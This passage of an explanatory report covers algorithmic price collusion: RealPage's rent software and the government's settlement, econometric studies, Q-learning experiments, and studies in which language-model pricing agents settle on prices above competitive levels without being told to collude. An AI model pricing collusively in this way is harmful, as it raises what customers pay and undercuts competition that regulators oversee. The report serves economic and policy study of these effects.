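- **Floor and ceiling.** The programs never recommended less than roughly the lowest rent at comparable buildings, but they could recommend more than the highest.
- **The "governor".** If the best rent for today would bring in more revenue than yesterday's, the program recommended it. If it would bring in less, the program recommended the recent average instead. A landlord charging $2,000 might therefore see a rise to $2,040 at once, but not a fall to $1,960.
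- **Revenue protection.** When demand was too weak to fill a building, the program lowered the number of apartments it aimed to lease instead of cutting the rent to fill them.
- **Sold-out mode.** Once a floor plan reached its target occupancy, the program recommended the highest rent among competitors, even if some apartments were still empty.

In June 2023 a landlord with many empty apartments complained to RealPage that "something in your model is broken" because the software was not cutting rents sharply. RealPage replied that the model projected more revenue from leasing fewer apartments at higher rents.

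The complaint also says that RealPage made its recommendations hard to reject. A property manager could accept them all at once, but had to reject them one by one and give a business reason each time. A RealPage adviser reviewed the reasons and could take a disagreement to the manager's boss. RealPage also encouraged landlords to accept changes automatically, with default limits of 3 percent a day and 8 percent a week. It advised them to stop offering discounts such as a free month of rent.

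RealPage says that landlords can follow, modify or ignore its recommendations. The government's figures partly support this. From January 2017 to June 2023, landlords set a rent within 1 percent of the recommendation only 40 to 50 percent of the time. More than 85 percent of rents were within 5 percent of it, but the recommendation may not have influenced all of those rents. A landlord who ignored a recommendation of $2,000 might well have chosen something between $1,900 and $2,100 anyway.

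In some of the alleged conduct, competitors exchanged information directly, which didn't need software. At a RealPage user meeting in May 2021, representatives of 15 landlords allegedly spent about 15 minutes telling one another their plans for renewal increases and discounts.

### How a shared vendor can raise prices

When a landlord raises the rent, some tenants leave, and a landlord acting alone counts them all as lost. A vendor that wanted to maximise its customers' combined profit would not count those who moved to another customer's building as lost, so it would recommend a higher rent than the landlord would choose alone. Rents would rise if the landlords followed the recommendations, even if they agreed nothing among themselves.

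Suppose a building loses ε percent of its tenants when its rent rises by 1 percent, and a share D of them move to other buildings that use the same software. If the buildings are alike, the most profitable markup, meaning the gap between the rent and the cost of housing one more tenant, is

rent/ε for a landlord acting alone, and rent/[ε(1 − D)] for the group.

If the rent is $1,500, ε is 3 and D is 10 percent, the first markup is $500 and the second is about $556.

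The economist Joseph Harrington has argued that a vendor selling to rivals has a reason not to recommend prices above the competitive level. As Calder-Wang and Kim summarise his argument, such prices could put landlords off adopting the software. They reply that the gains from coordination grow as more landlords join, so a vendor could also keep its customers by showing them rising revenue.

Software could also arrive at the higher price by mistake. Rents tend to be high when demand is strong, so a crude analysis of past leases can make tenants seem less sensitive to rent than they are. Experiments with rents can also mislead. If several nearby buildings raise their rents at the same time, few tenants will leave any of them, because there is nowhere cheaper to go. The software would then estimate how tenants respond when the whole group raises rents, and use that estimate to set the rent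 for each building.

Higher rents do not prove that any of this is happening, because software can also help a landlord follow demand. A landlord with better forecasts cuts the rent sooner in a slump and raises it sooner in a boom. Calder-Wang and Kim work out what each explanation predicts:

| Comparison | If the software follows demand better | If the software coordinates rents |
|---|---|---|
| Users and non-users in a downturn | Users have lower rents and fuller buildings | Users have higher rents and emptier buildings |
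| Users and non-users in a recovery | Users have higher rents and emptier buildings | Users have higher rents and emptier buildings |
| Users with many or few other users nearby | Rents and occupancy move in the same direction | Rents are higher and occupancy is lower where there are many |

### What happened to rents from 2005 to 2019

Calder-Wang and Kim used yearly rent and occupancy data for apartment buildings in the 50 largest US metropolitan markets. By 2019 the data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments. They searched conference surveys, press releases and social media to find out which management companies used pricing software and when they started. By 2019 about a quarter of the buildings used the software.

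They first compared users with non-users among buildings of similar quality in the same metropolitan area. From 2008 to 2010, during the financial crisis and its aftermath, users charged lower rents and had fewer vacancies. In the recovery, especially after 2013, they charged higher rents and had more vacancies. The result from the downturn is strong evidence that the software helped landlords follow demand. It is also hard to reconcile with the government's claim that the programs resisted rent cuts in weak markets, although few buildings used them in 2009 and RealPage later changed some of the rules.

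Next, Calder-Wang and Kim compared neighbourhoods and found that where more buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. Better forecasting alone would not produce this pattern, and neither would stronger local demand, which should have filled the buildings. However, differences in costs between neighbourhoods could explain it.

To estimate buildings' costs, Calder-Wang and Kim modelled how renters chose apartments in ten cities from 2009 to 2019. The model estimates how many tenants a building loses when its rent rises and where they go. From this, the researchers calculated the markup each landlord would choose to maximise only its own profit, and the markup it would choose to maximise the joint profit of everyone using the same program. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives two estimates of a building's costs.

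Under the correct assumption, unexplained changes in those costs should be unrelated to outside factors that affect markups, such as how closely competing buildings resemble one another. The test compares how closely the two assumptions meet this condition. A score above 1.96 significantly favours joint profit maximisation, and a score below −1.96 favours independent pricing.

For 2009 to 2017, the score was 2.93 for users of RealPage's own program and 2.67 for users of LRO. There was no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. For 2018 and 2019, after RealPage had bought LRO, the score for full coordination among all its customers was 1.48, which is too low to settle the question. RealPage says it was still running the two programs separately then, which would fit this result.

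LRO users' rents also fit joint profit maximisation better, which is puzzling because, by the government's own account, LRO relied mainly on information that landlords typed in, and RealPage says LRO had no access to the YieldStar database. Perhaps software can coordinate rents without pooled nonpublic data, or perhaps landlords were getting that data by calling one another. The result could also reflect something the two groups of buildings had in common, such as costs that the model did not capture.

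Calder-Wang and Kim did not have access to the algorithms, and they say their results cannot show how coordination arose or whether it was illegal. Their test also ranks only two simplified accounts of pricing, so the better one could still be wrong. Because the data end in 2019, before RealPage launched AIRM, the study provides no direct evidence about the company's machine-learning models.

### Why one estimate is three times another

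If landlords using the same program had maximised their joint profits in 2019, their average markup would have been an estimated $24.9 a month per apartment higher than if they had priced independently. RealPage's disclosures suggest that its programs priced about 4.2 million apartments in 2023. Multiplying the two figures gives about $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year. The paper gives the annual figure as $1.5 billion, which does not match its own monthly total.

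A rough check with the formula above suggests that $25 is reasonable. The average rent in the ten-city sample was $1,431, and the typical building lost 3.26 percent of its tenants for each 1 percent increase in rent, so the markup under independent pricing would be about $439. Adding $25 requires only 5 or 6 percent of departing tenants to move to another building that uses the same program. In the model, 21 percent move to another building in the data, and about a third of the apartments in those buildings used pricing software.

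If all of RealPage's customers coordinated as one group, the difference would be $53.1 a month, or about $2.7 billion a year. Calder-Wang and Kim used that figure as the headline when they presented the work at a Federal Trade Commission conference in February 2026. The lower figure is safer because the test did not establish that the combined group fully coordinated.

In 2024 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers put the cost of coordination at $70 a month per apartment and $3.8 billion for 2023. These figures imply about 4.5 million apartments, so the number of apartments explains little of the gap. The council also used more recent rents. It reported that $70 was 4 percent of the rent, which implies an average rent of about $1,750. Scaling the $24.9 estimate to that rent would raise it to only about $30.

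Most of the remaining difference probably comes from how each study estimated tenants' willingness to move. Calder-Wang and Kim used data on individual buildings, while the council approximated this willingness from software use and average rents across metropolitan areas. The council also assumed coordination rather than testing for it, citing an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's work, so its estimate is not independent evidence that coordination happened. It described its results as a guide to the size of the cost, not as precise values.

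### Do full buildings gain from coordinating?

Luke Froeb, Steven Tschantz and Daniel Sokol object that landlords whose buildings are nearly full gain little from coordinating. Suppose the owner of a 100-apartment building would charge $1,800 if space were unlimited, but 110 households would want to live there at that rent. The owner can charge $1,900 and still fill the building. If coordination raised the rent the owner would charge with unlimited space to $1,850, the actual rent would still be $1,900.

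The average building in the ten-city sample was 94.8 percent full, and some vacancy between tenants is unavoidable, so landlords had few apartments left to fill. Calder-Wang and Kim allow the cost of housing another tenant to rise steeply as a building fills up, but their $25 is a difference in markups at the rents landlords charged, not a forecast of how far rents would fall. If landlords stopped coordinating and tried to fill their last few apartments, those rising costs would offset part of the reduction. Calder-Wang and Kim call their total a likely lower bound because other landlords probably raised their rents too, but accounting for limited space would lower it.

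The objection is weaker where landlords leave apartments empty to keep rents up. Calder-Wang and Kim compared neighbourhoods and found lower occupancy where more buildings used the same program, and RealPage's alleged revenue-protection rule would also have lowered occupancy. Coordination therefore probably mattered least in booming cities with hardly any vacant apartments, and could matter more in weak markets.

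### Limits on the data

The settlement treats the data used to train a model differently from the data the program uses at run time, when it generates a rent for a particular building. A model trained on thousands of old leases might learn that tenants offered a 6 percent increase leave twice as often as those offered 3 percent. The program then applies that pattern at run time.

At run time, RealPage may no longer use nonpublic data from competing landlords. It can use a landlord's own data and public information such as advertised rents. The Department of Justice describes two exceptions. If a building lacks two years of its own records and the landlord has no comparable building, RealPage may use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. RealPage may also make limited use of market surveys it collected before September 30, 2024.

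Nonpublic data from different landlords can be used for training only if it is at least 12 months old and does not come from an active lease. This is much stricter than the 45-day average in the Agri Stats settlement. Data this old would be almost useless for spotting a rival's rent cut.

RealPage's existing models must not distinguish between areas smaller than a state, and any new models that use competitors' data must treat the whole country alike. Landlords compete within cities, so this should stop a model from learning, for example, that tenants in Atlanta will accept larger increases than tenants elsewhere in Georgia.

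The rules do little to address the allegation in the government's complaint that AIRM made competing landlords react alike because they all used the same learned patterns. Landlords can still share a model trained on one another's old leases, although it will be less tailored to their city. The LRO result also makes it uncertain how much removing nonpublic data will reduce coordination.

### Limits on the software's design

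The settlement also changes most of the features that the government said kept rents high:

- Limits on daily increases and decreases must be symmetric, and the landlord must choose them.
- Landlords must be able to let recommendations fall as far below the market floor as they can rise above the ceiling.
- The program may not lower its leasing target to avoid a rent cut, and sold-out mode must use only the building's own information.
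- Landlords must set their own limits for accepting rents automatically, and RealPage may not make it harder to reject a recommendation or reward landlords for accepting one.
- RealPage may not collect new nonpublic market surveys for setting rents, or host discussions of pricing strategy among its customers.

A monitor selected by the government and paid by RealPage will serve for three years, with a possible extension of up to 18 months. The monitor can inspect the code and the records of how RealPage trains its models. This access is important because a landlord could not tell from a recommended rent whose data had gone into it. The settlement lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four, and states remain free to pass stricter rules.

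### Approval and the landlords' settlements

A group that favours tougher antitrust enforcement criticised the government's deal with RealPage, but the government told the court that the deal fully resolved the problem (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported on May 19, 2026 that a federal judge in North Carolina had approved the deal.

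The same court had approved Greystar's settlement with the federal government on March 2 (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*). In June it approved a $7 million settlement between the landlord LivCor and nine states (MLex, 2026, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*).

It is too early to expect clear evidence of how the RealPage settlement has affected rents. RealPage had 180 days from the court's initial order to make most of the required changes. Since most leases last a year, many tenants will not be offered a rent from the revised software until 2027. Even then, researchers will have to separate the settlement's effect from ordinary changes in supply and demand, perhaps by comparing RealPage's customers with similar landlords who never used its software.

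## Experiments on collusion between pricing algorithms

Calder-Wang and Kim had to infer from rents what RealPage's software was doing. In a simulated market, researchers know every cost, can calculate the competitive price exactly, and can rerun the market with one thing changed. They have used such markets to test whether pricing programs reach high prices without being told to and while sharing nothing but prices. One of these experiments also varies what each seller can see.

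*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates the idea that separate pricing algorithms might collude to about 2015. That year Salcedo argued that well-designed algorithms would inevitably collude, assuming each could periodically decode the others. The computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak had already found in 2008 that learning algorithms held back output, which raises prices. Output fell even further when the algorithms had no memory and so could not punish a rival. The algorithms may simply have failed to learn what was profitable.

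### How Q-learning sets a price

Many of the later experiments use Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price it could charge. Each cell holds the program's estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. The situation is usually the pair of prices the two sellers charged last period, so with 15 possible prices the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells.

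After each period the program updates one cell:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′)].

Here s is the situation, p the price charged, π the profit just earned, and s′ the next situation. max Q(s′) is the highest number in the row for s′. The discount factor δ measures patience, as d does in the collusion condition, and the learning rate α sets how far one period's experience moves the estimate. Suppose a cell holds 5.00, the seller earns 0.30, and the highest number in the next row is 5.20. If α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95, the new value is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 4.94), or about 5.04.

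The program usually charges the price with the highest number in the current row. Sometimes it picks a price at random, because it can learn whether another price is better only by trying it. It has no information about costs or demand when it starts, and nobody tells it that it has a rival.

### The 2020 experiment

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning programs compete in a market with two similar sellers. Each unit costs 1 to supply. The competitive price is about 1.47, and the monopoly price, which would maximise the sellers' joint profit, is about 1.92. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions, and a session ended only when both programs' strategies had stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row.

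The study measures collusion by profit:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π is a seller's average profit, πᴺ its profit at the competitive price and πᴹ its profit at the monopoly price. The measure is 0 under competition and 1 under full collusion. In this market πᴺ is about 0.223 and πᴹ about 0.338, so a seller earning 0.300 has captured 67 percent of the possible gain. Profit is a better guide than price, since a seller that charges more than the monopoly price loses money by it.

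The programs typically settled on prices a little below the monopoly level and well above the competitive one. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers rose but was still substantial with three or four. It also persisted when sellers' costs differed and when demand changed randomly.

High prices alone would not have settled the doubt about the 2008 study, because the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. In this market, the best secret cut from the monopoly price raises a seller's profit for that period from 0.338 to about 0.412. So Calvano and colleagues forced one of the trained programs to cut its price. The other program responded by cutting its own price, and both prices then gradually returned to their earlier levels. The programs had learned to punish a price cut and then raise prices again, which is what economists mean by collusion.

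*Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, a follow-up by Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, tested the programs in a setting where cheating was harder to identify. Given enough time, the programs still learned to collude, but they started price wars after slumps in demand as well as after cheating.

### Too slow and too fragile?

The algorithms took hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. A shop that changes its price once a day would need about 1,370 years to complete 500,000 periods. A website that changes its price every minute would need just under a year, but demand and rivals' behavior would hardly stay the same for that long. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that prices began to rise long before learning finished.

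The best-known critics, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, argue that the collusion appears too slowly to matter to a real company, and only if the companies have in effect coordinated on which algorithm to use (summarised in Cao and Hu, 2026, *LLM Collusion*). A rival with a different program might also exploit an algorithm that is still learning.

The choice of algorithm matters. One team proved that another common learning method always reaches the competitive price under standard assumptions about demand. In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), neural networks, which replace the table with a more flexible formula, settled on prices about 12 percent above the competitive level. Cao and Hu also cite conflicting results for algorithms that have no information about competitors. Li and Mehrotra found that such algorithms reach the competitive price,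 but Hansen, Misra and Pai found that prices can still rise if the sellers' price experiments happen to move together.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), who studied German petrol stations. They didn't know which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it from sudden, lasting shifts in a station's behaviour, such as more frequent price changes or faster reactions to a rival. They treated the station as an adopter from then on.

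Cao and Hu report that in places with two competing fuel stations, margins rose by 28 percent when both adopted pricing algorithms. A margin of 8 cents a litre, for example, would rise to a little over 10. Margins did not rise when only one station adopted. Software that only helped a station forecast demand or save on staff should have helped a lone adopter too, so this pattern points to weaker competition.

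The study relies on a guess about which companies adopted pricing software, and its data don't show what the software did. The software may have learned to punish price cuts, as in the simulations, or someone may have programmed it to match any cut immediately, which would have much the same effect without any learning.

### Language models reach high prices quickly

A language model's training data already includes a great deal about business, so it doesn't need a long additional training period before it sets prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents into Calvano's market in runs of 300 periods. Each agent received both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, along with its own sales and profits, but not the demand formula. It could also write notes for itself to use in the next period.

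The researchers tried two prompts, with 21 runs of each. In both, they told the agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. In the first, they added that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. In the second, they reminded it that a firm usually sells more when it charges less than a competitor.

Prices ended up above the competitive level with both prompts. With the second prompt they averaged 1.69, about 15 percent above that level. With the first they were higher still, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the sellers' joint profits came close to the monopoly level. When asked, agents given the first prompt also knew that a lower price sells more, so the reminder in the second prompt did not work by telling agents something new.

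In August 2026, Fish and colleagues updated the paper with results from GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. With the first prompt, its prices averaged 1.79 and its profits were 43 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. But when Keystone, a consultancy, ran longer experiments with GPT-4o and o3-mini, prices settled at the competitive level. Keystone attributes the difference to the newer models and the extra time. The GPT-5.2 result makes the first explanation less convincing, but the GPT-5.2 runs also lasted only 300 periods, so the extra time could still explain the difference.

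Fish and colleagues then looked for a reason in the agents' notes. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars and let the agent choose a price again. The price rose by 0.039 on average, about 4 percent of the gap between cost and the monopoly price. Notes about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. These effects are small, but they show that the agents' notes influenced their prices.

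Evidence that the agents punished price cuts is weaker. After a rival's price fell by 10 cents, an agent with the first prompt charged about 1 cent less on average in the next period, and one with the second prompt hardly reacted. Such a mild response would not make undercutting unprofitable. The agents may have kept prices high because they wrongly expected a price cut to start a price war.

The agents in this experiment could not talk to each other. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers colluded significantly more when they exchanged messages. *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* (Neves and Bussmann, 2026) found that whether the simulation ran in English or Portuguese also influenced the outcome.

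Asking the model may not help a company that worries about this. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would help sellers collude, and its answer was no.

### What happens when only one seller can see

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) directly varied what the agents could see. It used the same market and an open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Normally both agents could see each other's past prices, but in one version of the experiment only one could see the other's.

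The reasoning behind the test extends the collusion condition. Suppose a company notices a rival's price cut with probability ρ. If C is the profit from colluding, D the profit from undercutting and N the competitive profit, collusion requires each seller's discount factor to be at least

(D − C) / [D − C + ρ(C − N)],

where ρ describes the other seller's view. With C = 12, D = 18 and N = 8, as in the earlier example, the threshold is 0.60 if the rival always notices. It is 0.75 if the rival notices half the time, and about 0.86 if it notices a quarter of the time. A seller that cannot see is therefore a danger to the cartel because the *other* seller can cheat safely.

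The researchers prompted each agent to use a discount factor of 0.95 (patient) or 0 (short-sighted). They ran each version ten times for up to 1,000 periods, stopping a run early if the two prices stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods.

| Two sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient, both see past prices | $1.80 | 22% |
| Both short-sighted | $1.47 | 0% |
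| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, only one sees the other's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Larger and smaller language model, both patient | $1.78 | 21% |
| Language model and Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| Language model and Q-learning program that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |

In a typical run of the unequal-data version, the agent that could not see its rival's prices stayed at $1.60. The other agent first raised its price, got no response, then settled at $1.55 to take some of its rival's customers.

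Giving the second seller the same data as the first raised the average price from $1.58 to $1.80, or about 14 percent. A rule that gives every competitor equal access to market data could therefore raise prices for their customers, even though it seems fair, particularly to small companies. The better-informed seller would also gain, because it earns about 0.277 per period at prices of $1.55 and $1.60, while each seller earns about 0.327 at $1.80. It therefore has a reason to share its data with its rival, and a vendor of such data has a reason to sell it to every seller.

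Keppo and colleagues say their results support the theory behind the government's RealPage case, but they do so only in part. Their agents saw one rival's exact past prices, while RealPage's software pooled data from thousands of buildings. The experiments also didn't include a market in which neither seller could see the other's prices, the closest match to a rule that bans sharing for everyone.

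In a smaller rerun with GPT-5-mini, unequal patience and unequal data again lowered prices, but the price levels were stranger. Two patient agents charged $2.31, 57 percent above the competitive price, and agents with unequal data charged an average of $2.09, 42 percent above it. Both prices are higher than the monopoly price. If both sellers charged the average, the first pair captured only about 14 percent of the possible gain from collusion and the second about 83 percent, so here unequal data was better for sellers as well as customers. Two short-sighted agents priced too low, charging barely more than cost. The agents appear to be poor judges of price, with errors that depend on the prompt, rather than a skilled cartel.

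In the same rerun, an instruction to avoid collusion lowered the price charged by two patient agents from $2.31 to $1.04. But a company that profits from high prices has little reason to add such an instruction, and a regulator would struggle to check whether it had.

### More sellers and different programs

Economists expect collusion to get harder as the number of sellers grows. In Keppo and colleagues' main experiment, two patient agents took 195 periods to settle, three took 208, four took 542, and five had not settled after 1,000. Prices averaged $2.00 with three sellers, $1.63 with four and $1.51 with five. According to the study, these were 36, 11 and 3 percent above the competitive price.

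Those percentages understate the overpricing because they all use the competitive price for *two* sellers, which falls as more sellers are added. With the study's demand formula, it is about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five, so actual prices were about 46, 23 and 15 percent too high. Three sellers charged exactly what a monopolist would. The five-seller figure is also an average of the *lowest* price in each run's final period, so most of those sellers were charging more. Adding competitors clearly reduced the overpricing, but prices stayed above the competitive level even with five sellers.

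Mixing types of program prevented collusion better. Keppo and colleagues first trained the Q-learning programs against each other and then paired them with a language model. The language model tried holding its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learning program kept jumping between prices and never responded. This fits den Boer and colleagues' objection that collusion requires sellers to end up with compatible algorithms.

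Mixing language models is a less reliable safeguard. When Keppo and colleagues paired a model of 32 billion parameters with one of 14 billion, the larger one set a steady price and the smaller one gradually learned to follow it. The pair took more than twice as long to settle on a price as two equal models did, but the price was almost as high.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested cheap models from four providers in markets with four sellers. When all four sellers used Claude, or all used Gemini, they captured 72 to 79 percent of the extra profit available to a monopolist. DeepSeek sellers captured 24 percent. GPT sellers captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. Adding Gemini to a mixed market made it more collusive than the single-model markets of the models in it, because Gemini started with the highest prices and kept them. Adding Claude made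 a mixed market less collusive than those single-model markets, because Claude lowered its prices when its rivals did. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

### When both sellers ask the same model

In these experiments, each seller reacts to its rival's prices. Cao and Hu describe how two sellers can collude without watching each other if both get their prices from the same language model.

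Each seller can charge a high or a low price. In one of the paper's examples, each earns 3 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the seller with the low price earns 3.5 and the other earns 1.5. Each seller therefore earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other charges.

The model's *propensity*, θ, is the probability that it favours high prices at a given moment. Its *fidelity*, ρ, is the probability that the advice it gives a seller matches what it favours. If ρ is 1, both sellers always get the same advice, and if ρ is 0.5, the advice is random. Companies usually want consistent answers, so they turn down the model's randomness setting, which raises ρ.

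From time to time the provider retrains the model on the sellers' results. If sellers who received high-price advice earned more on average, θ goes up. Suppose θ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.9. A seller told to charge the high price then has an 82 percent chance that its rival was told the same, so it earns 0.82 × 3 + 0.18 × 1.5 = 2.73 on average. A seller told to charge the low price earns 0.18 × 3.5 + 0.82 × 2 = 2.27. Retraining therefore makes the model recommend high prices more often. If ρ is only 0.6, the averages are 2.28 for the high price and 2.72 for the low price, and retraining pushes prices down.

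The retraining mistakes a correlation for a cause. High prices go with higher profits here because the rival usually received the same advice, not because charging more itself makes a seller earn more. Rent-setting software could make the same error when rents rise together.

High prices can last only if fidelity exceeds

ρ = ½ × [1 + √((2 − r)/r)],

where r, between 1 and 2, measures how profitable high prices are. In the example r is 1.5, which gives a threshold of about 0.789. Below it, the model always ends up recommending low prices. Above it, the result depends on where the model starts. When ρ is 0.85, a model with a starting propensity under about 0.15 drifts towards low prices, and one that starts higher tends to settle at about 0.85. It then still recommends a low price now and then, which would make the pattern harder for an authority to spot.

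How often the provider retrains the model affects prices because small batches of data are noisy. Cao and Hu simulated a model with ρ at 0.85 and a starting propensity towards high prices of 0.5. When they retrained it after every round of pricing, 15 percent of runs ended with high prices. The share rose to 70 percent with 4 rounds per batch, 95 percent with 16, and 100 percent with 64. Infrequent retraining removes the chance fluctuations that might move the market back towards competition. But if the model starts with a very low propensity towards high prices, large batches make competition more certain.

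A revised version of *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* (Cao and Hu, 2026) adds that sellers can push prices back down by using different providers or by ignoring some of the advice. Lee's results suggest that using different providers is not enough when the models can also react to one another's prices. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, another theoretical paper, also finds that customers lose when competitors' algorithms make similar predictions, and that companies may even accept less accurate predictions to coordinate better.

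The weakest part of the argument is the retraining, which requires the provider to learn from both sellers' prices and profits. Cao and Hu point out that several AI companies collect users' conversations by default, but that doesn't show that any of them retrains a model on merchants' results. Their model also leaves out what a seller might tell the AI about its own business, which would make the AI's advice to the two sellers less alike.

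### Trading algorithms that hold back

Something similar can happen in financial markets, where algorithms choose how aggressively to trade rather than what price to charge. Suppose several funds know that a share trading at $100 is worth $110. If they all buy heavily, the price jumps and the opportunity disappears. If they all buy slowly, each makes more money, but any one of them would gain by buying faster than the rest.

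Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found two ways in which learning algorithms could come to trade less aggressively. In the first, each algorithm holds back because it has learned that aggressive trading moves the price and leads the others to trade aggressively too. Calvano's programs used the same kind of threat, but here the market price reveals when an algorithm has stopped holding back.

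The second involves no threat. An algorithm tries an aggressive trade, loses money through bad luck and never tries it again, so its estimate of that trade's value in the Q-learning table stays too low. If all the algorithms learn in the same way, they all become too cautious and earn more as a result. According to Fortune, the study calls this "artificial stupidity". Other investors lose out in both cases because the share price takes longer to reflect what the informed traders know.

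The second mechanism isn't collusion by Calvano and colleagues' definition, since nobody is punished for trading aggressively. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) proves that prices can also stay high in an ordinary product market when one seller's strategy cannot include threats. An authority that looks for punishment as proof of collusion would find none in such a market, though customers would still be paying too much.

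### From simulated markets to real ones

Simulations are good at isolating the causes of collusion because a researcher can stop one company from seeing its rival, keep everything else the same and repeat the test ten times, which would be impossible in a real market. They are much worse at showing how often collusion occurs. Almost all the pricing experiments here use some version of the same small market, in which customers never change, no new company enters and no manager overrides the program. Results also differ on which language models collude, and new versions replace those models within months.

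Fish and colleagues say that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing. But Keppo and colleagues say these uses are too recent to have produced much public data, so there is still no study of language models comparable to the German petrol study.

The main field evidence from 2026 covers AI pricing more broadly. Fish and colleagues report that Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang found faster markup growth at companies that adopted it. The share of pricing jobs that involve AI has also risen more than tenfold since 2010. Collusion would make markups grow faster, but so would software that is better at finding customers who will pay more. The German study could separate the two explanations because it used information on which stations competed with each other. Researchers could do the same for AI pricing by checking whether a company's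 markup rises when it adopts the software or only once its rivals have adopted it too.

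## Logistics platforms: Amazon and China's LOGINK

The pricing programs in most of these experiments had access to little more than prices and their own results. Amazon has far more information about the independent merchants who sell through its website, because it also stores and delivers many of their goods. It also sells products in competition with them. LOGINK, a Chinese government platform for exchanging freight data, sold no products, but US officials feared that China would use the data to help its exporters. There is good evidence that merchants' data reached Amazon's retail business, but no comparable public evidence about LOGINK.

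### What Amazon sees of its sellers

Anyone can look up a product's price, reviews and sales rank on Amazon. Amazon also knows how many people searched for the product, opened its page, bought it and returned it. Suppose a merchant raises the price of a lamp from $25 to $27, and weekly sales fall from 1,000 to 900. Competitors can see the new price, but Amazon can also see how much sales fell. It could use that information to price its own lamp without testing a price increase itself.

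Amazon can infer some of merchants' plans from their inventory. Merchants who pay Amazon to store and ship their goods send stock in advance, so Amazon knows how much each one has in its warehouses and how much is on its way. If 8,000 lamps are due to arrive in March, the merchant is probably planning a promotion, and Amazon could cut its own price first. Amazon also delivers some orders that customers place on other websites, so it can see some sales outside its own marketplace.

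Amazon has leverage over the same merchants. It decides whose offer appears in the Buy Box, the part of a product page with the purchase button, sets the fees merchants pay, and sells them advertising. In August 2026, federal regulators and 22 states sued Amazon, alleging that it had made billions by manipulating what brands and sellers paid for ads (Selyukh, 2026, *The U.S. sues Amazon again*).

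### Evidence that the data reached Amazon's own shop

In April 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon employees had used merchants' data when developing own-brand products. One employee had obtained figures on a car-boot organiser made by Fortem, a small Brooklyn company, before Amazon launched similar organisers. The figures included Fortem's sales and what Amazon earned on each sale. Amazon said it barred employees from using nonpublic data about a specific seller to decide which own-brand products to launch.

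Amazon's rules allowed employees to use aggregate data, which it defined as data on a product with at least two sellers. Fortem accounted for 99.95 percent of the organiser's sales, so the aggregate figure was almost identical to Fortem's own. The three-company minimum in the Agri Stats settlement would have a similar weakness on its own, but the settlement also limits each company's share of the data. The report shows that employees had access to Fortem's figures, but the order of events doesn't prove that those figures influenced Amazon's product.

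The European Commission was already investigating Amazon. In November 2020 it issued a statement of objections, a formal list of charges, which preliminarily found that Amazon was dominant in France and Germany, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts commitments by Amazon barring it from using marketplace seller data* (2022). The Commission said at the time that large amounts of nonpublic seller data flowed directly into the automated systems of Amazon's retail business, which used it to adjust Amazon's offers and help decide what to sell. Amazon could therefore avoid some of the ordinary risks of retail, such as stocking a product nobody wants.

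The Commission closed the case in December 2022 by accepting binding commitments from Amazon, so it never made a final finding that Amazon had broken the law. Digital Watch's *Amazon made public commitments to change behaviours concerning non-public seller data* explains that Amazon promised not to use nonpublic data about independent sellers' activities to compete with them, even after combining it with other data. The promise covers both Amazon's own products and the other brands it stocks, according to BEUC's *Commission antitrust decision obliges Amazon to give consumers more choice* (2022). Malay Mail (2022) reported that it also applies to Amazon's software. The Commission worried most about automated systems, which a ban covering only employees would have missed.

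Amazon also agreed to treat all sellers equally when choosing the Buy Box offer, and to let merchants in its Prime programme choose their own delivery company. It may not use what it learns through Prime about those delivery companies' terms and performance to help its own delivery business. Without that rule, giving merchants more choice would have let Amazon see into another set of competitors. The seller-data commitment lasts five years, and an independent trustee monitors compliance.

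### The Digital Markets Act

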